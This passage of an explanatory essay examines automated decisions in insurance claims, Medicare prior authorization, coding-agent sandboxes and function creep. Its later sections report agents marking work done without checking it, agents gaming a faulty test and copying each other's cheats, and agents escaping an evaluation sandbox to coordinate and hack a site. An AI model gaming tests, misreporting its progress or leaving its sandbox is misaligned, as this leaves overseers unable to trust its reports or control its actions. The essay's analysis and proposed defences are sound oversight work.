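Suppose a traveller reports that someone stole a £180 suitcase from a hotel lobby. An insurer's program might sort the claim using five questions.

1. Was the policy in force that day, and does it cover theft abroad?
2. Is the claim below the limit for automatic payment, say £250?
3. Is the customer's history of claims unremarkable?
4. Has the customer supplied what the policy requires, such as a receipt and a police reference number?
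5. Does a fraud model rate the claim as low risk?

If every answer is yes, the program pays within seconds. Otherwise it escalates the claim to a member of staff.

The insurer can answer the first three questions mostly from its own systems, but none of the five answers establishes that anyone stole a suitcase. The insurer pays because an investigation could cost more than £180 and because it expects most customers to be honest. It accepts a small risk of being cheated, much as eBay did when it granted every buyer's first appeal.

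Lemonade, an American online insurer, automates more than half of its claims and pays more than half instantly, according to Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary*. It spends about 6% of its premiums on handling claims. These are company figures, and the first two count claims rather than money. Small claims are the easiest to automate, so the share of claim money paid automatically is probably lower.

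Neither the figures nor an insurer's financial results show how many decisions were right. Lemonade's *LMND Shareholder Letter Q4 25* reports that claims in its European business cost 74% of premiums in 2025, down 16 percentage points from a year earlier, and attributes the drop to better pricing and customer selection. That explanation is plausible, but refusing valid claims would also lower the ratio.

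### Automatic approval and automatic denial

An insurer's mistakes cost different people money depending on their direction.

| | Wrong approval | Wrong denial |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses money | The insurer | The customer |
| Who is likely to notice | The insurer, if it rechecks paid claims | The customer, if they understand the policy |
| What the insurer gains by finding it | It can stop further losses | It has to pay the claim |
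| Limit on the direct loss | The limit for automatic payments | The value of the claim |

A customer whose claim is wrongly denied may assume that an exclusion applied and give up. The insurer's accounts then look slightly better, so it has no prompt to investigate. If software may approve claims but must escalate every possible denial, its unsupervised mistakes are wrongful payments, which the insurer has the best means and the strongest reason to find. Lemonade adopted roughly this rule, saying in 2021 that it didn't let AI reject claims.

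One drawback of the rule is that some people will submit false claims for £240 once they learn that claims under £250 get little scrutiny, and AI-made photos of damage make that easier. A daily cap on automatic payments would limit the losses, but honest customers still pay for fraud through their premiums.

The argument also depends on the company that approves claims spending its own money. Many large American employers self-insure, which means they pay for their workers' medical care themselves and hire an insurer to process the claims. In October 2026, Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers were suing UnitedHealth over alleged improper approvals and undisclosed fees in such plans, as Emerson (2026) reports in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*. The allegations may fail, but they show why the asymmetry can disappear. An administrator that approves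 a bad claim with an employer's money has less reason to find the mistake, so the employer needs access to the records and its own audit.

Escalating claims to human reviewers can also hurt customers. If an insurer pays half of all claims in seconds and leaves the rest in a queue for two months, it can truthfully say that its software never denies a claim, but some people will give up waiting. A rule against automatic denial therefore needs a deadline for the human decision.

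### What a medical bill can show

An American medical bill uses codes for the patient's diagnosis and each treatment. Some errors are obvious from the codes alone. If a clinic bills twice for one X-ray, or bills for a hip replacement when the only diagnosis is a broken wrist, a program can flag the problem and a person can easily check it.

Whether someone who has broken a hip needs a fourth week of rehabilitation depends on how well they walk, whether they can manage stairs and whether anyone at home can help. Their doctor's digital notes may cover all of this, but a second doctor could interpret them differently.

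PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna, is a borderline case. It compares treatment codes with diagnosis codes and flags pairs that don't match a list. A 2023 lawsuit alleges that Cigna's doctors then denied flagged claims in batches, at about one a second, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. A doctor can't read a patient's file in a second, so if the allegation is true, the doctors signed the denials without reviewing the files.

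Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool and not AI. It says the tool checks the codes for common, low-cost procedures after the patient has had them, so nobody goes without care. This is a reasonable defence of the code check, because confirming that two codes don't match takes no medical training, and a doctor who studied the file for ten minutes would usually find the same mismatch.

This defence is weaker when a denial depends on medical need. Suppose Cigna's list doesn't pair a vitamin D test with a patient's diagnosis. The codes look the same whether the test was pointless or the doctor had an unusual but good reason to order it. Patients who have already had the test don't risk going without it, but they may be billed for it.

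### The UnitedHealth case

UnitedHealth's disputed tool, nH Predict, goes further beyond the record by estimating how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought. The lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's traditional Medicare insurance.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. According to Potter, an algorithm had determined that his rehabilitation was complete. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

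The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and predicts the number of days of care. Such a prediction can be accurate on average and still badly wrong about one person, as Robodebt's averaged incomes could be. A good discharge planner could start from the prediction and change it after seeing the patient.

In 2023 UnitedHealth called nH Predict a guide for families and care providers, denied using it to make coverage decisions, and said those decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. But internal documents show that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If managers enforced it, employees had little freedom to treat the prediction as a guide.

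The estate's lawyers filed the case in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Payerchin, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reported then that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The company has since had to hand over internal information. The central allegations remain unproven, and Potter reports that UnitedHealth and Cigna were still fighting their cases in September 2026, as was Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict and faces a similar suit.

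### What appeals show about accuracy

The "90% error rate" that news reports often give for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that insurers or judges overturned about 90% of the denials that patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The 90% is the reversal rate for those 200 appeals and doesn't measure errors in the other 99,800 denials.

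Potter also gives figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023 the plans decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get before treating a patient. They denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The share appealed is sixty times the figure in the complaint, so the two sets of numbers can't be meaningfully combined.

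Based on the 2023 figures, about 384,000 denials were appealed, and at least 307,000 of those appeals succeeded. The successful appeals represent roughly 10% of all denials. As with YouTube's copyright claims, the overall error rate depends on how many uncontested decisions were wrong. Here, 2.8 million denials were uncontested, so the rate could be anywhere from about 10% to about 98%.

Even the 10% figure is accurate only if every reversal corrected a mistake. Insurers can fairly reply that many appeals succeed because the doctor sends a test result that was missing the first time. The insurer may then have decided correctly on the evidence it had, even though the patient needed the treatment all along. The distinction matters little to the patient, but it affects the remedy, because a better decision program won't supply a missing test result.

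A reversal rate above 80% on appeal is a strong reason to examine the denials that nobody appealed. Independent doctors could review a random sample of 3,000 of them to estimate how often they disagree with the denials, to within about two percentage points. At half an hour per denial, the review would take 1,500 hours, or about a year for one doctor. That would be a small expense for information about 2.8 million decisions, but insurers have little reason to pay for it because the findings could oblige them to pay for more care.

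### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until 2026. That January, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-state pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). It covers 41 types of service that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. The pilot uses software to assess whether a treatment is clinically appropriate and fits Medicare's coverage rules, as Yaver (2026) explains in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*.

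There is a reasonable case for checking these treatments in advance, because traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for ordering more. The USC Schaeffer Center notes that prior authorization could save money and steer patients away from unnecessary treatment, but could also delay care they need.

The way CMS pays for the reviews is harder to defend. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the six technology companies doing the reviews earn a share of the savings from requests that don't lead to a paid claim. CMS added safeguards: a human clinician must review every denial, poor quality scores reduce a company's pay, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The last safeguard works only if patients appeal. If WISeR patients appealed as rarely and won as often as Medicare Advantage patients did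 in 2023, a company would keep its payment on about nine denials in ten.

Human review seems to have some effect. In Texas, companies initially approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) takes these numbers from a Washington Post analysis cited in a lawsuit. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that were initially rejected, which suggests that without them, more than half of those rejections would have become denials that a person would not have made. These figures are better evidence about the software than an appeal rate, because they don't depend on patients deciding to object. Medicare Advantage plans approve 92% of requests nationally, but WISeR covers only suspect services, so a lower rate there doesn't by itself show that its reviewers are too strict.

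The pilot began badly. In letters Hanson describes, CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. In Ohio, Innovaccer's online portal was still not working a month after it should have opened. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start. Sixteen hospitals in Washington State reported in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

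Much of this had little to do with AI, though patients wait just as long when the cause is a faulty web page. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes some delays to the broken portal, and reports that some Arizona doctors had approval from Zyter but didn't get paid because of a billing mismatch.

The first study of the results appeared in JAMA, a medical journal, in October 2026. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes how Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six pilot states with those from elsewhere, before and after the pilot began. In the pilot's first six months, patients in those states had 15% fewer steroid injections than the trend elsewhere would predict, and their use of the other targeted services was nearly 20%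 lower.

The pilot very probably caused most of the fall. In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, Levin-Scherz (2026) notes that services CMS had planned to include in the pilot but never did showed no significant change. The data also cover patients outside Medicare, whom the pilot didn't affect, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

Neprash acknowledges that the study can't show whether patients needed the treatments they didn't get. Reviewers may have refused useless injections, or doctors may have stopped requesting useful ones to avoid the paperwork. The drop was largest in the first three months, when backlogs were worst, and then shrank, so some patients may only have been waiting. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly and that the extra work may end up changing little about who gets care.

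Outsiders have struggled to find out more. The letters became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, written for the foundation, Cohen (2026) says an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages shows "widespread delays and denials of care". Hanson is more cautious, noting that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. When Think Global Health asked the contractors about the pilot for *AI-driven pilot program delays access to care for Americans*, those in Texas and Oklahoma referred questions about the data to CMS.

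Congress has not settled the future of the WISeR pilot. In July, the Senate rejected a motion to take up a repeal, 46–50. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill containing it stalled. The law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could try to add a ban to the next one. Unless Congress ends it sooner, the pilot will run until the end of 2031.

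### State laws against denial by AI alone

Several states restrict the use of software to deny requests for care but still let it approve them. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to review requests but leaves decisions on medical necessity to a doctor or another qualified professional. It also forbids tools from relying solely on data about groups of patients, and the main complaint about nH Predict is that it does this. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making denials, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to use independent judgement in reviewing each denial based on medical necessity.

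These laws leave out many patients because federal law overrides most state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage and for self-insured employers' plans. A state law like California's would therefore not have helped Lokken. Since 2024, Medicare's rules have required Advantage plans to consider each patient's circumstances, and CMS has said that an algorithm's prediction alone can't justify ending care.

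A second weakness is that an insurer can satisfy a signature requirement without much thought. Doctors signed the Cigna denials, for example. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is stronger as written, but to enforce it a regulator would need evidence of how the medical director reached each decision. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, call for more openness about how AI tools approve or deny claims. The most useful figures to publish would be how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. A reviewer who spends one second on each case can hardly overrule any, whereas reviewers in Texas apparently overruled the software in more than half of the cases it had rejected.

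## Agent sandboxes

Coding should suit the proposal better than arbitration or insurance does. When an AI agent writes software, a checker can open the result, run it and compare it with the previous version. Software that handles insurance claims has to assess events that happened elsewhere, such as a theft in a hotel or a fall at home. A coding agent's operator can also decide beforehand what the agent can access.

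A sandbox for a coding agent is usually a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The agent gets a copy of the files it needs, a short list of tools, and little or no internet access. If the agent deletes everything, the operator discards the machine and starts another. The sandbox limits harm by restricting what the agent can reach, rather than by capping each decision as with refunds.

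### One task from instruction to release

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but its website charges £3.95 for delivery on an order of exactly £50. The steps below follow the process that *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes for agents that work unattended.

1. A developer assigns the agent the task of making delivery free on orders of £50 or more.
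2. A new virtual machine starts with a copy of the shop's code.
3. The agent finds the line that makes delivery free only above £50 and changes it to include £50.
4. It runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that each check one result, such as whether a £30 order pays £3.95.
5. It submits a pull request, a proposed change that shows the old and new lines side by side.
6. A person reviews the proposal and merges it into the main copy of the code.
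7. The shop releases the new version to its website.

| Step | What the log holds | What someone can replay | What someone can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Text, author and time | The same request, though the agent may respond differently | The whole task, by cancelling it |
| New machine | Version of the code, tools and permissions | The setup, if the operator kept the exact version of every component | Everything, by deleting the machine |
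| Edit | Each command, whether it succeeded, and the changed lines | The edits, but not reliably the model's choice of them | The edits |
| Tests | Commands and results | The tests | Nothing needs undoing |
| Pull request | The proposed change and the agent's description of it | The comparison of old and new code | The proposal, by closing it |
| Merge | Who approved it, when, and any comments | The tests on the merged code, but not the reviewer's thinking | The change, by merging its opposite (a revert) |
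| Release | Version number and time, then customers' orders | Past orders, by running them through the new code | The new version, but not what it did to customers |

The agent's work leaves the sandbox with the pull request but can do little harm until it is released. Suppose the new line accidentally makes delivery free on every order, and the shop takes 2,000 orders a day below £50. The shop would lose £7,900 a day until somebody noticed. Restoring the old version takes minutes, but the shop can hardly bill thousands of customers for delivery afterwards. Restoring it also wouldn't help customers if the mistake had exposed their home addresses.

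The shop could keep part of the limit by sending only 1% of orders through the new code at first, which would cut the loss to £79 a day. Someone would still need to check those orders before the shop released the code to everyone. Some companies release each change automatically once it is merged, so the approval in step 6 is their last chance to stop it.

An agent can cause harm outside its sandbox while still working inside it. Agents often need the internet to download software components, and some tasks require a password for a real service. If an agent has a working key to a shop's payment system, the sandbox limits damage to files but not to the shop's bank account.

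### What tests can settle

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research on AI agents published up to the end of August 2026. They regard software as unusually easy to inspect, because version history shows exactly what changed, tests check at least part of the intended behaviour, and developers can often reverse a bad change. In their view, a narrow coding agent with these aids may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that clicks its way through someone's account. They compare the evidence available in five settings:

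| Where the agent acts | Usual evidence of success | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with defined tools | Returned result, check of the final state, replayable trace | Whether a valid action was what the user wanted |
| Live website or desktop | Account state, receipt, separate query | Effects on the account or on other people |
| Work passed to another agent or a person | Task record, signed result | Whether the work is really complete and lawful |
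| Simulated world | Measurements inside the simulator, repeatable runs | Whether the agent learned the task or exploited the simulator |
| Robot or laboratory | Independent sensors, physical inspection | Whether the harm stays limited if the model or an instrument is wrong |

The sandbox provides the best evidence in this comparison, but that evidence doesn't establish what the user intended. For example, a customer might buy £55 of goods with a £10 voucher and pay £45. The agent's code makes delivery free because the goods cost more than £50, but the shop meant the £50 minimum to apply to the amount paid. Every test passes because none includes a voucher. Asking the agent to write more tests may not help because, as Zhu and Cai point out, those tests can rest on the same mistaken assumption as the code. The hotel in Portland had the same problem, but here thousands of customers may be affected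 before anyone complains.

Tests also provide little evidence about qualities nobody has specified. A change can produce the right delivery charge and still introduce a security hole or leave code that the next developer can't understand.

One successful demonstration is little evidence that an agent will handle the next fifty pull requests reliably. If an agent gets a type of task right 90% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance of five correct results in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

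### How often agents check their work

All of this assumes that somebody runs the checks. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often a coding agent stopped work without running them. They took all 45 of the agent's sessions on Khan's workstation between April and October 2026 and divided them into episodes, each lasting from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes.

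A program then searched each episode for a check after the last edit. Earlier checks didn't count, because the last edit might have broken what had worked. Just running the changed code or opening the page in a browser counted as a check. Even so, the program found no check after the last edit in 25.1% of the episodes.

Khan tested those labels by reading random samples of 30. The label "unverified" was right in 25 cases and "verified" in 29. Applied to 1,000 episodes, those rates give:

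- 251 labelled unverified, of which about 209 really were
- 749 labelled verified, of which about 25 were not

The total is 234, so the corrected estimate is 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The first version of the program estimated 42.1%, mainly because it didn't detect the informal ways this agent checked its work.

About one episode in four is a lot, but the figure comes from one developer using one product. It could be too high, because the developer may have tested some changes by hand, which the log couldn't show. It could also be too low, because the program recorded whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counted as verification.

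The agent's own reports of progress were worse evidence. It marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, but for 57.8% of them it ran no check between the edit and the mark. Only 4.5% of all its checks were formal tests. Running the changed program once may reveal a fault just as well, but a formal test stays with the code and anyone can rerun it later.

In 40 of 3,548 cases the agent requested an edit that never succeeded, so a log of requests alone would list changes that didn't happen. More worryingly, 1,326 log records contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys. Khan and Kumar built a tamper-evident log that leaves out the contents of messages, commands and files. It was a fifth of the original size and held no credentials, but an auditor using it would need the version history to see what an edit changed.

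### What two studies of programmers measured

Even a perfect log of checks wouldn't show whether the finished software was good. Two studies in 2026 tracked programmers' output after they began using AI. Both cover other AI coding tools as well as agents in sandboxes, so they are indirect evidence about the design.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

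The study attributes roughly a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and the study could not determine how much of it AI caused. It also checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and found that the typical pull request had nearly doubled in size.

The flat revert share is good news, because a large increase in broken code would probably have raised it. But a revert happens only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to remove that change instead of patching it. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They also estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, so there were more reverts even though their share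 stayed flat.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. With less human review, some faults could stay hidden and never lead to a revert, although customers would still report the obvious ones.

Like this company, other organisations are reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, their human reviewers wrote about a third as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and a little under half as many on other pull requests.

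Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, who were less likely to be using AI too. Among developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unattended, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

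They explain the gap by the human work between writing code and releasing it. In their model, the output of one stage is an input to the next, where it has to be combined with human effort such as review. If AI multiplies the first stage's output by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how heavily the next stage depends on that input, and σ is how easily extra input can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ were 0.5, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. A company that wants a larger increase has to add reviewers, speed up review or stop requiring it.

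The 30% figure leaves out private code and most developers, since few had published a release before adopting AI. A release can also contain more than it used to. But the study also covered four app marketplaces, where more new apps appeared but people's total use of new apps in the three months after launch didn't rise.

| Measure | Change | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
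| Pull requests per developer (He and colleagues) | 2.09 times | Changes that developers proposed | Whether the changes were useful |
| Share of reverts (He and colleagues) | Slightly lower | Faults that someone noticed and undid | Hidden faults, and faults that someone patched |
| Commits (Demirer and colleagues) | Up 180% | Coding activity | Whether the code reached anyone |
| Releases (Demirer and colleagues) | Up 30% | Versions that developers published | Quality, and how much each version contains |
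| Use of new apps (Demirer and colleagues) | No rise | Whether people wanted the result | Software that companies use internally |

None of these measures is an error rate, which would again take an audit sample, this time of merged changes.

### When agents game the tests

The delivery bug and the misread voucher rule were honest mistakes. Agents can also deliberately pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents pick up this habit from each other, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

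Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution would fail. Its instructions were not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem. In the shop example, a faulty test might require a delivery charge on a £60 order that should be delivered free. A cheating agent would add a line that charges for delivery only on that order.

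When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to read. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents saw that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. When team agents didn't see it, 4 out of 68 cheated.

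When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated, probably because the record had shown them code that passed.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Here the record didn't label any work as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when honest agents didn't.

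The 94% doesn't predict how any company's agents will behave. The experimenter planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task had a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

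It does show that testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate how often a team will cheat. A company that measured a 7% cheating rate in agents working alone and then let them share their work would have changed the deployment domain, even though the model, task and sandbox stayed the same. The agents' errors would also be correlated, because they copy the same trick.

The logs in these experiments were complete, and the cheating was visible in the code. A person reading the special line for the £60 order would spot it in seconds, but it would pass an automatic test, and people are reading fewer of these changes. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that agents can't see and therefore can't easily write code to fit. An operator could also hide each agent's work from the others until someone has checked it, but this would remove much of the benefit of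 using a team.

### Checking that the sandbox is closed

Keeping agents apart works only if the separation holds in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went outside the evaluation they were in and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for the evaluation organisation METR, found that they had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

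Zhu and Cai cite a report in which Anthropic, another AI developer, described similar failures, with its unreleased models taking unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests. Some of the test environments were misconfigured, and others had internet access by design. Both developers' cases show that an operator can wrongly believe a sandbox is closed, but they don't show how often ordinary sandboxes fail, since the developers were testing unusually capable or less restricted systems.

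Isolation is therefore an assumption that the operator needs to check, and the sandbox's log is poor evidence for it because the log may miss an agent's use of a route that the designers didn't know about. A separate system outside the sandbox should record network traffic so that an auditor can compare the two records, as in Doğru's method for databases. The operator can also test the boundary by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside, or by placing a unique phrase in one agent's files and searching for it in the other agents' files. The operator should repeat these tests after every change to the tools or permissions.

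Such tests cover only the escape routes that someone thought to try, so the operator should also limit what an agent could do if it got out. For example, the operator could give it passwords that expire within an hour and block its access to customers' data and payments.

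## How use spreads beyond the chosen domain

The boundary of a deployment domain is harder to test than a sandbox, which an operator can test by trying to get out of it. The boundary is often just a phrase, such as "documents-only construction disputes", and people can change what the phrase covers without changing the software.

Legal scholars call one version of this problem function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. A shop that raises its automatic refund limit from £50 to £60 is doing slightly more of the same thing. Using refund histories to decide whose accounts to close gives the system a new function, even though the engineers may only have added one query to an existing table. Koops argues that people who complain of function creep are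 pointing out that a change that looked like more of the same was a change in kind, and are asking for a debate about it.

When someone openly decides to expand a system's use, other people can object and ask for new evidence, but announcing the change doesn't provide that evidence. The expansion still counts as scope creep, in the sense used here, if the system's use outgrows the domain that justified it.

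An essay from the AI Now Institute criticises definitions like Koops's for treating function creep as an exception. It argues that taking on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect creep in normal operation. This seems right for language models, which can take on a new kind of case when given new instructions. But even if every system creeps, people still need a way to tell which changes matter, and Koops's distinction between more of the same and a change in kind is a good start.

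### Planned expansion

The American Arbitration Association planned to widen the use of its AI Arbitrator before anyone had filed a case. On 17 September, in *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), it promised to start with construction cases in November and add other industries, dispute types and higher-value claims in 2026. It repeated the plan at the launch on 3 November, in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). By February, slides in its *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026) named commercial cases as a future domain.

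As of March 2026, the AI Arbitrator had not issued any awards. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) attributes this partly to the requirement that both parties agree to use it. On 15 May the law firm still described the system as limited to construction disputes, and on 12 June the association still described adding more dispute types as a future possibility. The association's web page now offers the system for commercial cases too. The page doesn't date this expansion, but it very probably came after mid-June.

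The association didn't need to rewrite its rules to do this, because the launch rules already covered all two-party disputes on its platform. The restriction to construction was only a decision about which cases to accept. The association alone interprets the rules, and it also decides whether a case fits the platform.

The value limit is just as loose, since neither version of the rules gives a dollar figure for the "low value" cases that the law firm Akin Gump described in February. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 mention two limits that users see on screen, but neither restricts the size of a claim. The platform takes only claims for money, and it doesn't offer binding arbitration in California. The $2,500 filing fee discourages small claims more than large ones, since hardly anyone will pay it to recover $4,000.

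The association's published evidence for the step is thin. Its web page advertises savings in "commercial and construction cases", but according to the answers further down, the figures come from construction disputes. Akin Gump also reports a projection that a typical low-value case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. At the midpoints, that is a saving of 44%, about twice the 20–25% that the association reported from testing. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, which may not prepare it well for a dispute about a software licence. The association says it evaluates the system's reliability and bias to support expansion. Error rates from commercial cases would be much better evidence than the savings.

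The association's reasons for expanding are sensible enough. It says starting with a narrow type of case let it test the system's accuracy and oversight, and that demand for affordable justice is growing. Andrew Barton, the vice president in charge, told Akin Gump that it was approaching the AI Arbitrator "as a platform, not a one-off tool". The association also announced its plans early, so this isn't function creep in Koops's sense. But commercial disputes are a much broader category than construction disputes. They include unpaid invoices, which resemble a builder's claim for payment, and arguments about whether a business partner acted in good faith.

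An outsider can spot an expansion that lacks supporting evidence by checking which cases the operator's performance figures come from. If they all come from the old domain, nobody has yet justified expanding to the new one.

### Higher limits and new subjects

Legislators can also widen a domain, as they have with British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles disputes mostly online. Software helps people understand their problem and negotiate, but human members make the decisions. The tribunal's domain has therefore grown for reasons that have little to do with what a machine can decide.

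| From | Subject | Money limit | What a member may have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Strata housing, the province's term for condominiums | None | Whether an owner owes fees or broke a noise rule |
| 2017 | Small claims | C$5,000 | Whether a contractor did the work properly |
| 2019 | Vehicle injuries | C$50,000 | Who caused a crash, and whether an injury is "minor" |
| 2024 | Intimate images shared without consent | C$5,000 in damages at first | Whether the person in the image agreed to its being shared |

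The 2019 step was the most controversial. The province's public car insurer was losing more than C$1 billion a year, so the government capped compensation for pain and suffering from minor injuries at C$5,500. It also gave the tribunal the power to decide which injuries were minor. Trial lawyers, who earn fees from injury cases, challenged the tribunal's new powers in court.

In *Trial Lawyers Association of British Columbia v British Columbia* (2021), the province's Supreme Court agreed with the association that the government had given the tribunal work that Canada's constitution reserves for senior courts. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2022, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal. The case was about who may decide such claims, so its outcome is little evidence of how accurately the tribunal decides them. The question also mattered less by then, because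 in May 2021 the province had replaced most lawsuits over new crashes with no-fault benefits.

All of these steps were public and lawful, but someone who supported the tribunal in 2016 as a cheap way to settle arguments about condominium fees had not endorsed its use for injuries or intimate images. The cap on damages also doesn't limit the harm in an image case, since nobody can recall a photo that strangers have already copied. But the person in the photo needs a quick order to take it down, and an online tribunal may be the fastest place to get one.

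A rise in the money limit is easy to notice, but a change in the facts that a member has to find is less obvious and often more important. For example, a building's accounts record strata fees, but there may be no record of consent to share a photo.

### A changing mix under the same label

A domain can also change while its description stays the same. Suppose the retailer's program refunds parcels that the carrier marks as lost. It wrongly refunds 0.1% of home deliveries. The carrier then starts using lockers, whose scanners sometimes go offline and make delivered parcels look lost, so the program gets 5% of those claims wrong. If m is the share of claims that involve lockers, the overall error rate is

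(1 − m) × 0.1% + m × 5%

| Locker claims | Overall error rate | Wrong refunds per million claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 1,490 |
| 10% | 0.59% | 5,900 |
| 30% | 1.57% | 15,700 |

The program, its rules and its £50 limit are the same in all three rows. A retailer that audited its refunds when lockers were rare would have a figure that was accurate at the time but no longer described its business.

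When Covid-19 reached American hospitals in 2020, Epic's sepsis prediction tool was still predicting sepsis in hospital patients, but the patients had changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of those patients were dangerously ill, so not every extra alert was a mistake. But the University of Michigan's hospital switched the tool off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021).

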